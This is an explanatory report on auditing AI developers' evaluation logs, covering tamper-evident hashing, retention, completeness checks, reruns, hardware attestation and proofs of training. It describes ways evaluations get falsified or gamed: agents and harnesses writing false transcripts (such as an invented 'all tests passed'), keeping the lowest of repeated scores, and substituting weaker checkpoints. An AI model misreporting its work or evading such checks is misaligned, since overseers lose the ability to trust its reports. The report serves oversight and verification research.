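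Even with these measures, a researcher who has spent three weeks with a company's best prompts will remember some of them. Charnock and colleagues argue that, under strict enough rules, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk of passing on what they learn than employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. This is a fair point about the size of the risk, although a company can choose its employees. Brundage and colleagues mention a technical alternative, software that lets an outsider test a model while each side keeps its material hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this approach, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

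Developers can also use secrecy to hide bad news. OpenAI's terms would have allowed it to remove an embarrassing fact that was not public. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and would have evaluators say whether a removal affects their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits.

### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

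When access is voluntary, the developer can make it as narrow as it wants. On 3 August, the investigators at OpenAI proposed a wider set of data that would have given them more confidence, but said they could also continue with what they had and state the limits. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the wider set would need much more time. It reversed that decision on 12 August, after its own check showed how incomplete the first set was. Otherwise, the published report would have been based on about a third of the activity.

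An auditor who hopes to be given access again may also soften its report. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from granting access, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they took no payment from OpenAI apart from free computing. Few auditors are this open about the pressure, but others probably feel it too.

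Charnock and colleagues discuss contracts that would let a developer block publication altogether. Such contracts might persuade nervous companies to take part, but the public would then learn only that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend that evaluators control what they publish.

Voluntary cooperation by companies has so far given outsiders deeper access than any law. The investigators had an agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face, and they read over a thousand transcripts that the company said were unredacted. The AI Office can demand documents, but in November it was still analysing replies to its letters. Auditors in Illinois will have no legal claim to the material until 2028. Amodei has promised outside reviewers "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk staff, and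 OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar commitment. These promises are valuable, but either company could withdraw its promise just when the log contained something it didn't want outsiders to see.

### Too much to read

Reading the 12,000 hacking transcripts in the invented log would take one person about 2,000 hours at ten minutes each, roughly a working year. AI analysis at OpenAI cost about $300 per transcript in computing. At that rate, analysing the invented hacking tests would cost $3.7 million, though attempts of 300 steps should be much cheaper to analyse than OpenAI's enormous transcripts.

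Random sampling solves the problem only for common behaviour. If the six runs CyberScoop reported were the only break-ins among Anthropic's 141,006 runs, a random sample of 300 would have had a 1.3% chance of including one. A 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. Looking for rare events means searching every run, which in practice requires AI tools, and these failed in some way in both reviews.

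Auditors can measure how often a tool fails, for example by planting transcripts with a known problem and counting how many it finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, it probably misses around a tenth of similar cases. Auditors should also read a small random sample of the transcripts the tool called clean, and ask for a list of every environment or test it did not cover. That list matters most in Anthropic's case, because the missing incident was in a set of transcripts that the search did not cover.

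Reviewing an ordinary evaluation log takes less work than one might expect from these numbers. The auditor usually has a question about particular entries, such as why a score fell between two checkpoints, and can start from the settings and scores. She needs to search every transcript only when looking for something the scores would not reveal.

### The incentive to keep less

Full logs may be used as evidence against the company that kept them. If a model helped to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would want every transcript in which an earlier checkpoint broke into a similar system. Charnock and colleagues describe a comparable case, in which an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They warn that voluntary assessments could create legal risk for well-meaning companies and protect those that refuse to take part.

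Anthropic kept its runs, searched them and published four embarrassing incidents, and the AI Office then sent it further questions about incidents. A company that had deleted its old runs in June would have had nothing to find, and the deletion probably wouldn't have broken any express rule.

Companies that delete their logs take a risk as well. Hugging Face had its own records of the July attack. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts, it would have faced the accusation unable to show what its models had done or why. Logs can also help a company defend itself in court. A developer in California can more easily argue that it made a statement in good faith if it has the entries its staff relied on at the time.

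Contracts can reduce a developer's risk in sharing a log with an evaluator. The evaluator can promise to tell the developer about any court demand for the log and to ask for confidential treatment. But these terms only limit who sees the material, and Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will have to accept much of the risk, since the purpose of an evaluation is to find problems.

Those replies may persuade a company that expects to be found out, but they do little to persuade one that thinks its incidents will stay hidden, as Anthropic's did for months. Auditors could penalise companies for missing records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. An auditor could treat deleted transcripts the same way and not count the test towards the company's schedule.

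The strongest remedy is a legal duty to keep the full record, like the one New York passed and then dropped. Deleting transcripts would then be a violation for every developer, so a company that kept them would no longer face a risk that its rivals could avoid by deleting theirs. The retention period should start on the day of the test, so that it also covers models that never go on sale.

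## Checking that no entry is altered or missing

A duty to keep the full record would not stop a company from editing it. An auditor who opens entry 129 of the invented log in June needs to know whether anyone has changed it since 15 March, and whether the company ran tests that it never entered. Cryptography is very good at detecting changed entries but does almost nothing to reveal unrecorded tests.

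### Chaining the entries together

Entry 129 already contains a hash of the model's weights. The company can hash its log entries in the same way, but a separate hash for each entry gives little protection, because whoever edits the entry can replace its hash too. A hash chain makes every hash depend on all the entries before it:

1. The software starts with a fixed value h₀, such as a row of zeros.
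2. When the company finishes entry 1, the software joins h₀ and the entry end to end and hashes the result. The output is h₁.
3. It joins h₁ to entry 2 and hashes again to get h₂, and so on up to h₂₄₀.

As a formula, hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ entry j), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".

If someone later lowers the raw score in entry 129 from 39% to 36%, so that it no longer crosses the alert level, h₁₂₉ changes. Each hash is part of the input to the next, so all 112 hashes from h₁₂₉ to h₂₄₀ change. Deleting an entry or swapping two also changes h₂₄₀. An auditor who has the 240 entries and the original h₂₄₀ can recompute the chain and see that the last value no longer matches. She learns only that something changed, and needs some of the earlier original hashes to find out where.

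Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different logs can't end in the same hash unless the hash function fails. For logs of equal length, the proof works backward from the shared final hash to the last step at which the inputs differ. At that step, the function must have turned two different inputs into the same output. Nobody is known to have found such a pair for SHA-256, a standard hash function.

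### Checking one entry without the rest

To check entry 129 against h₂₄₀, an auditor needs every later entry, including virology transcripts the company would rather not show her. A Merkle tree would let her check entry 129 without seeing the later entries. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) specify one in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and note that the mechanism would work for any kind of data.

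The software hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that entry 129 is in the tree, the company gives the auditor the entry and eight other hashes. She hashes the entry herself and combines the result with each of the eight in turn:

| Step | Hash the company supplies covers | Combined hash now covers |
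|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 130 | 129–130 |
| 2 | Entries 131–132 | 129–132 |
| 3 | Entries 133–136 | 129–136 |
| 4 | Entries 137–144 | 129–144 |
| 5 | Entries 145–160 | 129–160 |
| 6 | Entries 161–192 | 129–192 |
| 7 | Entries 193–240 | 129–240 |
| 8 | Entries 1–128 | 1–240 |

If her final result equals the root she already holds, the entry was in the log in exactly this form. She has read only that entry and 256 bytes of hashes. In a log of 240 entries, the check takes eight hashes, or seven for the last 16 entries. In a log of a million entries, it would take at most 20.

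The company can build a smaller tree from the 200 transcripts inside entry 129. It could then prove that a particular transcript was one of the 200 without showing the others. This would make the random samples in the EU's Model Report more trustworthy. If the company fixes the smaller tree's root before the AI Office chooses transcripts by number, the company can't swap an unfavorable transcript for a harmless one.

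A hash can reveal information about a very short entry. Someone who knows that an entry contains only a percentage can hash all the possible percentages and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

### Depositing the latest hash with an outsider

None of this helps if only the company holds the hashes. It could edit entry 129, recompute the 112 hashes from there on almost instantly, and give the auditor the new h₂₄₀ as the original. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a recording tool for AI-assisted work, acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage could do this. Regularly depositing the latest hash with an independent service would address this, but the paper leaves that to future work.

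*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several ways to deposit the hash. A timestamping service can sign it together with the time, or it can be stored in a public log that nobody can shorten or a ledger that several organisations keep jointly. Each option requires trust in whoever runs the service. For an evaluation log, emailing the hash to the AI Office or the external auditor every night would be enough. The hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the transcripts, so a company could hardly refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. Neither the EU Code nor the three state laws require such a deposit.

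The company has to make deposits while testing is under way, because each deposit protects only what the log contained when it was made. The hacking test on checkpoint 33 ended at 03:47 on 15 March. If the company makes a deposit every midnight, it has about 20 hours to alter the result unnoticed, but if it makes one at the end of each month, it has more than two weeks. Dated deposits would also expose a company that left its tests until just before the audit, since it would have no deposits from the spring.

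Inspect stores a corrected score in the original log file, which changes the file's hash, so a legitimate correction would look like tampering. When the engineer removes the six successes, the software should leave the sealed entry unchanged and record the correction in a new one.

A company could also give the auditor one version of its log and the regulator another. Laurie and colleagues warn that their method doesn't prevent this, but the two recipients can catch it by comparing hashes. An auditor can check by herself that the company has only added entries to the log. If she holds the March root, which covers 129 entries, and receives the June root, which covers 240, she needs at most nine hashes to verify that the first 129 entries are the same in both.

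The AI Office could also keep hashes of the transcripts it obtained after deleting the transcripts themselves. It could then request the same transcripts two years later and check that the company has not changed them. If the company has destroyed any, the hashes would show that they are missing but could not be used to recover them.

### True copies of false entries

A valid chain with a timely deposit shows that an entry has not changed since the deposit, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. If someone had sealed the transcripts that OpenAI's agents partly falsified in July, the chain would have preserved the false parts too.

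In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the harness of aider, a coding agent, write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The harness also kept a hash chain over its own record, and the chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, the software that runs an AI agent and records what it does. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that can only be added to, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

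A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none that passed. The human annotators in the study checked other properties, so the finding that no framework passed depends on two models' reading of the code. A single counterexample would refute it, and the researchers have published their evidence. The sixteen frameworks are mostly coding agents and don't include Inspect. But Inspect also writes its own logs, so an outsider who has only an Inspect file is in much the same position.

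Records can lose content by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, 28 times with GPT-5.5. The model made 412 tool calls in total, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved records, though each record looked complete. Most of the missing calls came from replies in which the model sent several calls at once. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, so it refused the whole reply, asked the model to try again and saved neither the reply nor its own refusal. Another 14 calls contained a setting that SWE-agent rejects.

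In a hacking test, an auditor who read such a record would not see everything the model had tried, or that the harness had rejected about one call in eleven, which could have lowered the score. The gap therefore makes both elicitation and honesty harder to judge.

Reading the records more closely doesn't help much. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then asked three language models and a panel of people to identify the altered copies. The panel's verdict on each copy was the majority view of three annotators.

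| Reader | Altered copies it caught | Clean copies it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

These alterations were made carefully, so clumsier ones would be easier to spot. But an auditor who relies on an AI tool to read thousands of transcripts should not expect it to detect a carefully made omission.

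### A second record of each test

Dai and colleagues succeeded by keeping a second record that the harness could not write to. They placed a separate program between the harness and the model to store every request and reply, along with every process the agent started and every file it changed. A script then compared the two records. Entries missing from the harness's record were omissions, and entries found only there were invented or changed.

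To keep the test fair, they set the comparison rules before making 84 new runs with three harnesses. The script found 64 of the 66 alterations they then introduced. It reported no invented or changed content in the 84 unaltered records, but it correctly reported omissions in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent.

Another model was also given the rules and asked to slip one invented passage into each of 50 records. It succeeded whenever it reused a genuine sentence from the same record. A one-line fix stopped all of its attempts in a second round, but the stricter rule wrongly flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

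One of the two missed alterations changed "failed" to "passed" in the last output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the record of exchanges between the harness and the model had no copy of it. In a capability evaluation the result comes at the end, so a company using this method would have to record the scorer's output separately.

For a regulator, the important assumption is that whoever runs the second record is honest. Dai and colleagues tested this by asking the company that supplied the model for its own copies of all 708 exchanges, and every copy matched. A developer that tests its own checkpoint supplies the model, runs the harness and would keep the second record too, so nobody else has a copy to compare. The method would still expose a faulty harness or a careless evaluation team, but catching a deceptive company would require an outsider to run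 the second record, or at least to receive its latest hash every night.

The experiment was also small. Each task lasted at most seven minutes, and a hacking attempt in the invented log can last six hours.

### Nine missing entries

Suppose the company hands over 231 entries. The chain is valid, the last hash matches the one on deposit, and every transcript has its second record. The auditor still can't tell whether the company ran other tests without logging them.

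*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log alone can't show that no entries are missing. If one company ran 231 tests and logged them all, while another ran 240 and left nine out, their logs could be identical, including the hashes, signatures and deposits. Any method of judging the log alone would then give both companies the same verdict, and "complete" would be wrong for the second. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tool that makes changes to an agent's record detectable, but explicitly excludes completeness from the tool's goals.

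Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between checking that the recorded sales took place and checking that the books include every sale. For the second check, auditors start from documents the company didn't write, such as confirmations from its customers, and look for the matching sales in the books. Checking an evaluation log for missing entries likewise requires records that the developer didn't write.

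The easiest option is to fix the evaluation schedule before training. If the schedule has 240 entries and nine are missing from the log, the auditor can list those nine and look for a pattern. Two machine failures and a separate crash could plausibly explain the loss of all four tests on checkpoint 13, all four on checkpoint 49 and one chemistry exam. She should be much more worried if the missing entries are the hacking tests on checkpoints 34 to 42, straight after the 39% score. If nine gaps fell at random among the 240 entries, the chance that all of them would be hacking tests is about one in 420,000. A broken hacking harness could produce the same pattern innocently, so she would ask for the files of the failed runs and proof of the repair.

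The company can make this easier by logging an entry for every scheduled test, even one it didn't run. An entry such as "Not run, harness failure, repaired on 20 March" is enough if it goes into that night's deposit, because an explanation recorded that day is more credible than one written for the auditor months later.

The company has to give the schedule to an outsider before training starts, or it could write one later to fit the entries it has. The EU Code partly meets this need, because a signatory's Framework contains trigger points, and the AI Office receives the Framework and a dated list of changes.

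Registered schedules can still fail because the company chooses its own schedule and can leave out tests whose results it fears. Training plans also change: a run may stop early, go back to an earlier checkpoint or split into branches, and a scheduled entry may then no longer apply. A rule such as "every 5 × 10²⁴ operations, on every branch" handles these changes better than a list of dates. The auditor still has to learn about every branch, though, because comparing the log with the schedule won't reveal tests missing from a branch the company never mentioned.

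### Keeping the lowest of three

A log can also include every scheduled test but leave out unscheduled ones. Suppose a checkpoint solves 40% of hacking tasks on average. If the company runs a 50-task test three times and logs only the lowest score, the logged score will average about 34%.

The figure comes from the spread of the scores. With 50 independent tasks, the standard deviation of one score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. The lowest of three results lies on average about 0.85 standard deviations below the true value, which is 5.9 points. The bias grows with the number of runs. The last column shows how often the logged score would stay below the alert level of 38%:

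| Runs, lowest kept | Average logged score | Chance of a score below 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 34% |
| 2 | 36% | 56% |
| 3 | 34% | 71% |
| 5 | 32% | 87% |
| 10 | 29% | 98% |

The table assumes that the model has the same 40% chance on every task. If it instead always solves 20 of the tasks and never solves the other 30, every run scores exactly 40% and the company gains nothing by repeating the test. Real test sets lie between these two cases, so the true bias would usually be smaller than the table shows.

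Logged scores can become biased without anyone intending it. An engineer who sees a surprisingly high score may suspect a bug and run the test again, but accept a surprisingly low one. If she reruns only the high ones, the logged scores will tend to be too low, even though each decision seemed sensible. The registered schedule should therefore state how many times the company will run each test and how it will combine the results, for instance by averaging all completed runs.

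That rule doesn't reveal repeats that the company hides. If the company has kept the weights, the auditor can look for hidden repeats by running the test again herself. A single score varies too much for her to tell 34% from 40% on one checkpoint. But if her scores on a dozen checkpoints averaged about six points above the company's, with the same tasks and harness, hidden repeats would be a likely explanation.

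### Matching the log to the computers' records

The system that assigns tests and other work to computers usually keeps its own list of jobs. An auditor can compare this list with the evaluation log in both directions, as Zhao recommends for agents' actions. A log entry with no matching job suggests that the test never ran, while a test job that isn't in the log suggests that somebody left it out. If the list contains 275 test jobs and the log accounts for 240 final runs, 20 crashes and nine debugging runs, the auditor can ask about the remaining six.

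The comparison is strongest when different people keep the two lists. An evaluation team that wants to hide a result can't easily edit the records of the team that runs the data centre. A company acting as a whole can edit both lists, unless it rents its computers from a cloud provider that keeps its own records. Job lists can also miss small tests. If a checkpoint is already running on a server for employees to use, an engineer can send it 50 tasks without starting a new job, and only the server's record of requests would show the test.

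Researchers who work on verifying international AI agreements have proposed a stricter check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer shows that its declared work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres. This could expose a hidden training run, but a hidden evaluation would use far too little compute to be noticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) aims to detect only large-scale undeclared uses.

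A rough calculation shows that a test uses very little computation compared with training. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations to produce one token. A hacking test with 200 attempts, 300 steps per attempt and 1,000 tokens per step therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Rereading the conversation at every step might raise this a hundredfold, to 1.2 × 10²², which is 0.004% of the hypothetical training run.

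Compute accounting is much less precise than that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference would be enough for about 400 of these hacking tests.

Two other proposals would measure from outside what the computers do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a checker hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. It would then have trouble explaining the traffic from a hidden test, at least if the test's results left the building. But the company would have to accept outside equipment on its network, and no current law discussed here could require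 that.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead tries to recognise declared work from the electric current that a chip draws. The method worked when the checker had a reference recording of every declared kind of work, and failed when one was missing. Even with a complete set of recordings, it would presumably miss hidden repeats of a scheduled test, because the second and third runs would draw current in much the same way as the declared run. The auditor would also have to count the runs.

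### Asking the people who ran the tests

Interviews can reveal what no system recorded, such as why an engineer ran a test again. An auditor can ask each member of the evaluation team separately how many times they ran the hacking test on checkpoint 33 and what they did with the other results. Precise questions work best. Someone who knows about the job records will hesitate to give a wrong number when asked "How many jobs did you start on 14 March?", but can easily say yes to "Did you follow the schedule?"

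Staff may still forget, protect a colleague or repeat an account the company agreed on beforehand. The company may also choose whom the auditor meets, and the engineer who knew about the repeats may have left in April. The auditor can use job records to find out whom to ask for, since they normally include the name of whoever started each job. California's protection for employees who report suspected violations also helps a little, because an engineer can go to the Attorney General without waiting for an auditor to ask.

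## Checking that the scores came from the model in question

Even if the auditor has all 240 entries of the invented log, knows that nobody has altered them and has found no hidden repeats, the scores could belong to another model. The company might have run the hacking test on the weaker checkpoint 25 and entered the result under checkpoint 33. It might have trained two models side by side and logged the tests of the less capable one. Or its engineers might have gone back to an earlier checkpoint and continued training from there, so that some scores come from a branch that never led to the released model.

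Scores can come from the wrong model without anyone cheating. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often change a model between the version they give outside testers and the version they sell. Commercial evaluation services don't prevent such mix-ups either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the services it examined from Amazon, Google and OpenAI signs its results cryptographically. Ansari adds that a determined developer could test a substitute model, misstate which model it tested or alter the software that reports the results.

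To rely on entry 129, the auditor needs to know which file the company says it tested, whether the test ran on that file, and whether the model on sale was trained from it.

### Hashes and stored checkpoints

Entry 129 gives the hash of the weights as 9f2c…e41b. If the company has kept the checkpoint, the auditor can hash the stored file and compare the two hashes. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a two-terabyte file takes about half an hour. A match shows that she has the file the log refers to. If the company deposited the entry that night, the match also shows that the file existed by then.

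A match doesn't show that the test ran on that file, because the company could enter the correct hash of checkpoint 33 beside scores from checkpoint 25. It also doesn't show where the file came from, because two checkpoints one training step apart have hashes as different as those of two unrelated models.

The main cost is storage, which comes to 120 terabytes for all 60 checkpoints. A company that can pay for the training run can pay for the disks, but each stored copy is another one that someone could steal, so the company has a fair reason to delete most of them.

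At release, the auditor can compare the hash of the final logged checkpoint with the hash of the released model. This works only if the company releases the exact file it tested, not a copy with rounded weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cryptographically secure audit trail, in effect a signed history of every change to a model. An outsider could use it to check that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few known changes. The trail would have to cover changes made for efficiency, and the outsider would have to trust the hardware and software that recorded it.

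### Running some of the tests again

An auditor who has the weights, the tasks and the harness can repeat a test and compare the scores. She doesn't have to repeat all of them. Suppose 12 of the 240 entries are false, and a re-run exposes any false entry she picks. If she picks 52 entries at random, she misses all 12 only if they all lie among the other 188:

P(all missed) = (188/240) × (187/239) × … × (177/229) ≈ 0.049

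Re-running 52 entries, a little over a fifth of the log, therefore finds at least one false entry with 95% probability. The fewer false entries there are, the more re-runs she needs:

| False entries among 240 | Random re-runs for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 24 | 27 |
| 12 | 52 |
| 6 | 94 |
| 3 | 151 |
| 1 | 228 |

A company can hide a dangerous result with a single false entry, so the auditor should always re-run the entries that matter most, such as scores just below an alert level and those of the release candidate, along with a random sample of the others.

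Re-running the tests would take little computing power. Even if each test took 1.2 × 10²² operations, the higher of the earlier estimates for a hacking test, 52 re-runs would use about 0.2% of the computation that trained the model. Finding a place to run them is harder. The auditor would have to either trust the set-up on the company's computers or use her own and take custody of weights that thieves would want. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, where staff have little outside contact and there are tight limits on what information can leave.

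The calculation also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false entry, but scores vary by chance. Suppose checkpoint 33 really solves 44% of hacking attempts, and the company logged a weaker checkpoint's 36% instead. With 200 independent attempts per run, each score has a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, and the difference between two runs of the same checkpoint has a standard deviation of about 4.8. If the auditor flags only re-runs that beat the logged score by at least eight points, they will wrongly flag about one in 20 honest entries and catch a false entry like this one only about half the time.

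She would then need 106 re-runs, not 52, for a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the 12. About 100 of the 106 entries would be genuine, and they would produce about five false alarms, compared with two or three correct flags, so a flag would only tell her which entries to investigate further. As with hidden repeats, real scores would vary somewhat less than this.

The auditor can run a sharper test on the logged transcripts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so she can feed the transcripts to checkpoint 33 and measure how likely it was to write those replies. If another checkpoint wrote them, they should be slightly less likely on average, and over the roughly 60 million tokens in entry 129 even slight differences add up. She needs the weights and the exact settings for this test, but she doesn't have to run the harness.

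Deleted checkpoints are a bigger obstacle. If the company keeps every fifth checkpoint, the auditor can re-run only 48 of the 240 entries. A company that knows which checkpoints it will keep can put its false entries among the others, and the auditor would not find them even by re-running all 48.

The auditor can prevent this by choosing which checkpoints the company must keep. She could secretly draw 12 of the 60 checkpoint numbers before training and reveal each one only after that checkpoint's results have been deposited. If the 12 false entries are on 12 different checkpoints, re-running every test on the checkpoints she drew has a 95% chance of catching at least one. The chance falls to 49% if the false entries are all on three checkpoints.

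Once a model is available through a public API, anyone can repeat the tests without the weights or the developer's permission. However, this covers only the released version, and safeguards may lower the scores. Scher and Thiergart doubt how well it would work against a developer that wanted to deceive. For instance, the developer could recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to another model.

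### Watching a test

An inspector can also sit with the evaluation team while it runs a test, which Scher and Thiergart suggest when secure hardware is not available. She can hash the weights file herself just before the test loads it, then hash the results when the test ends. This keeps the weights on site and avoids running the test a second time.

An inspector can be sure which model was tested only if she attends the test. Attending all 240 tests in the log would be impractical, since the hacking test on checkpoint 33 alone ran overnight for more than 18 hours. If the company knows which tests she will watch, it can run only those properly, so she should pick them at random and at short notice.

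She also has to be sure that the computer is doing what she sees on the screen. A hashing program supplied by the company could be rigged to print any value, so she should bring her own. Scher and Thiergart warn more generally that inspectors may struggle to tell whether the code they see is the code that runs. Deeper access would help, but it would also give inspectors more secrets to leak.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

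With attestation, a chip takes over part of the inspector's work. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. An attested evaluation could work like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. The developer loads a test program that both sides have approved into the protected area, and the chip hashes the program.
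3. The program hashes the model's weights, puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the hashes of the program, the weights and the questions, along with the score.
5. The auditor checks the signature with the public key and compares the hash of the weights with the one in the log.

If the hardware is sound, the signature shows that this score came from this file. The auditor doesn't see the weights, and the developer doesn't have to see the questions. If the chips that serve customers also signed the hash of the model they were running, the auditor could check that the tested model was the one on sale. She still needs to read the test program carefully, because the signature would be just as valid if the program contained an instruction for the model to answer badly.

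Large models don't fit on one chip. NVIDIA's widely used H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the invented model's two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 H100s. Ansari's earlier survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reports that NVIDIA's protected mode did not yet work across several chips, though the company had said its next generation might allow it.

The developer also owns the chips and can take them apart. Researchers have broken SGX, Intel's protected area for ordinary processors, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. According to Scher and Thiergart, NVIDIA did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. Someone who extracted a chip's key could sign any score. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless or dishonest evaluation team, but less well against a whole company with hardware experts and time. Ansari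 rates it as only partly effective when a state-level attacker runs the model.

Anthropic and Google already sign some of what their models write, so that when a customer sends a model's earlier reasoning back, the company can confirm that its own model produced it. These signatures are little use to an auditor of Anthropic, because Anthropic holds the key and could sign any text. Ansari also considers certificates that would tie each answer to its question, the weights and the protected hardware. An auditor could use them to check the 200 transcripts in entry 129 one at a time, but no company offers such certificates.

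### Zero-knowledge proofs of results

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer would first publish a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. It would then run the evaluation and compute a proof that the committed weights gave these answers to these questions. The auditor could check the proof on her own computer. She would still have to trust the developer's claim that the committed weights belong to the right model, but she wouldn't otherwise have to trust the developer, a chip or an inspector.

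South and colleagues designed such proofs for evaluation results, and Ansari treats their research as the foundation of this work. Researchers have shown that the method works for small models, but for the largest ones, producing the proofs takes orders of magnitude more time and computing power than would be commercially viable. Some researchers reduce the computation by proving only selected parts of the calculation. Others combine the proofs with trusted hardware, which again requires trusting the chip.

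Question-and-answer tests like the virology exam suit the method best. In a hacking test, the model exchanges hundreds of messages with another computer, and the proof would cover only the model's side unless the developer also proved what the other computer did.

### Tracing a checkpoint to its training run

Besides checking the test and the file, the auditor wants to know whether the released model was trained from that file. Researchers have worked on this since at least 2021, when Jia and colleagues introduced "proof of learning". The trainer saves snapshots of the weights and a list of the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some stretches of training to see whether they produce the next snapshot. Saving enough snapshots makes the method too slow for large models.

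In 2023, Shavit proposed that the chips themselves save and hash the snapshots, so that inspectors could check a sample of chips, but left a secure and efficient way to check them to future work. The same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed a test that relies on a model remembering data unusually well for a short time after seeing it. The test can support a claim that a trainer used certain data, but it often misses extra data that the trainer did not disclose.

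Others tried zero-knowledge proofs of training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports a proving time of just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. The invented model has a trillion weights. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each of its 600,000 steps would take about 28 hours to prove, and the whole run about 1,900 years.

### Training Witnesses

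Liu and Sharma built a much faster system that accepts a small chance of missing a false step. Their software runs beside the training program and writes a record called a witness. At every training step it does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the batch of training data, and the optimiser state (the running statistics that training carries from one step to the next).
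2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. It hashes these records to get a random number, which decides whether to check this step. In the experiments, it checked 1% of steps.
4. If it checks the step, it repeats the declared calculation from the same starting point and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, chains it to the previous one and never uses that signing key again.

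The trainer can't cheat only on unchecked steps, because the software records each step's result before drawing the number that determines whether the step is checked. The fingerprints at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next, so nobody can swap the weights in between.

Because hashing all the weights at every step would be too slow, the software multiplies each block of weights by a fixed, narrow block of random numbers and hashes the much smaller product. The hash serves as a fingerprint, which an auditor can also compute from a stored checkpoint. If the fingerprint of checkpoint 33 matches the one recorded at step 330,000 of the run that produced the released model, she knows that the run passed through that checkpoint.

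Adding undeclared data to training also changes the optimiser state, which the software compares whenever it checks a step. The chance that k such steps all go undetected is therefore at most about 0.99^k, which is 90% for ten steps and 5% for 300. A company that replaced all 10,000 steps between checkpoints 32 and 33 would almost certainly be caught, but a few false steps would usually go unnoticed.

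The guarantee is weaker for a change designed to preserve both the fingerprint and the optimiser state. The check then depends on one randomly chosen weight, so it is likely to miss the change unless a large share of the weights were altered. Liu and Sharma tried this attack on a model with 100 million weights, searching for changes that would alter its answers to certain texts without showing up in the fingerprint. The fingerprint check detected all the altered models they plotted. The better a change was hidden, the less it could alter the chosen answers without damaging the model's performance on ordinary text. They used short texts, and a company with more time might do better.

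A trainer could also repeat the whole run until the checks happened to miss every false step. Liu and Sharma respond that the verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned one as a failure. They add that a trainer relying on luck alone would need about 100 full training runs, but this doesn't follow from a 1% checking rate. A single false step would escape on the first run 99% of the time, and 300 false steps would all escape about once in 20 runs. The protection comes from the registration rule, which would be awkward to enforce because long training runs often crash and restart for innocent reasons.

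The system's overhead is low enough to make it worth considering. For a model with about two billion weights on two H100s, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The invented model is 500 times larger, and nobody has tested the system at that size. If the 19% held, a 12-week run would take up to 16 days longer, and few companies would accept that delay unless the law required it.

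The system depends mostly on a small program that holds the signing keys and runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify it. To test this, they gave the software to an AI agent running on Kimi K3 and told it to produce a valid but false record, which it failed to do in eight hours. They write that they did not carry out a full professional security audit. A leading AI developer could spend months on the problem with some of the best engineers in the field. Liu and Sharma's mathematical proofs also assume a stronger, slower kind of protection for the program than they used when measuring speed, so their strongest guarantee does not apply to the version they measured.

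The auditor needs a separate record for each branch. The record for a helpful-only version would start at the checkpoint where that version split off, and she would have to confirm that this checkpoint appears in the main record. Reinforcement learning in post-training raises a further problem because the model produces much of its own training data. The record would show which data went into each step, but not whether the data came from the model's own attempts.

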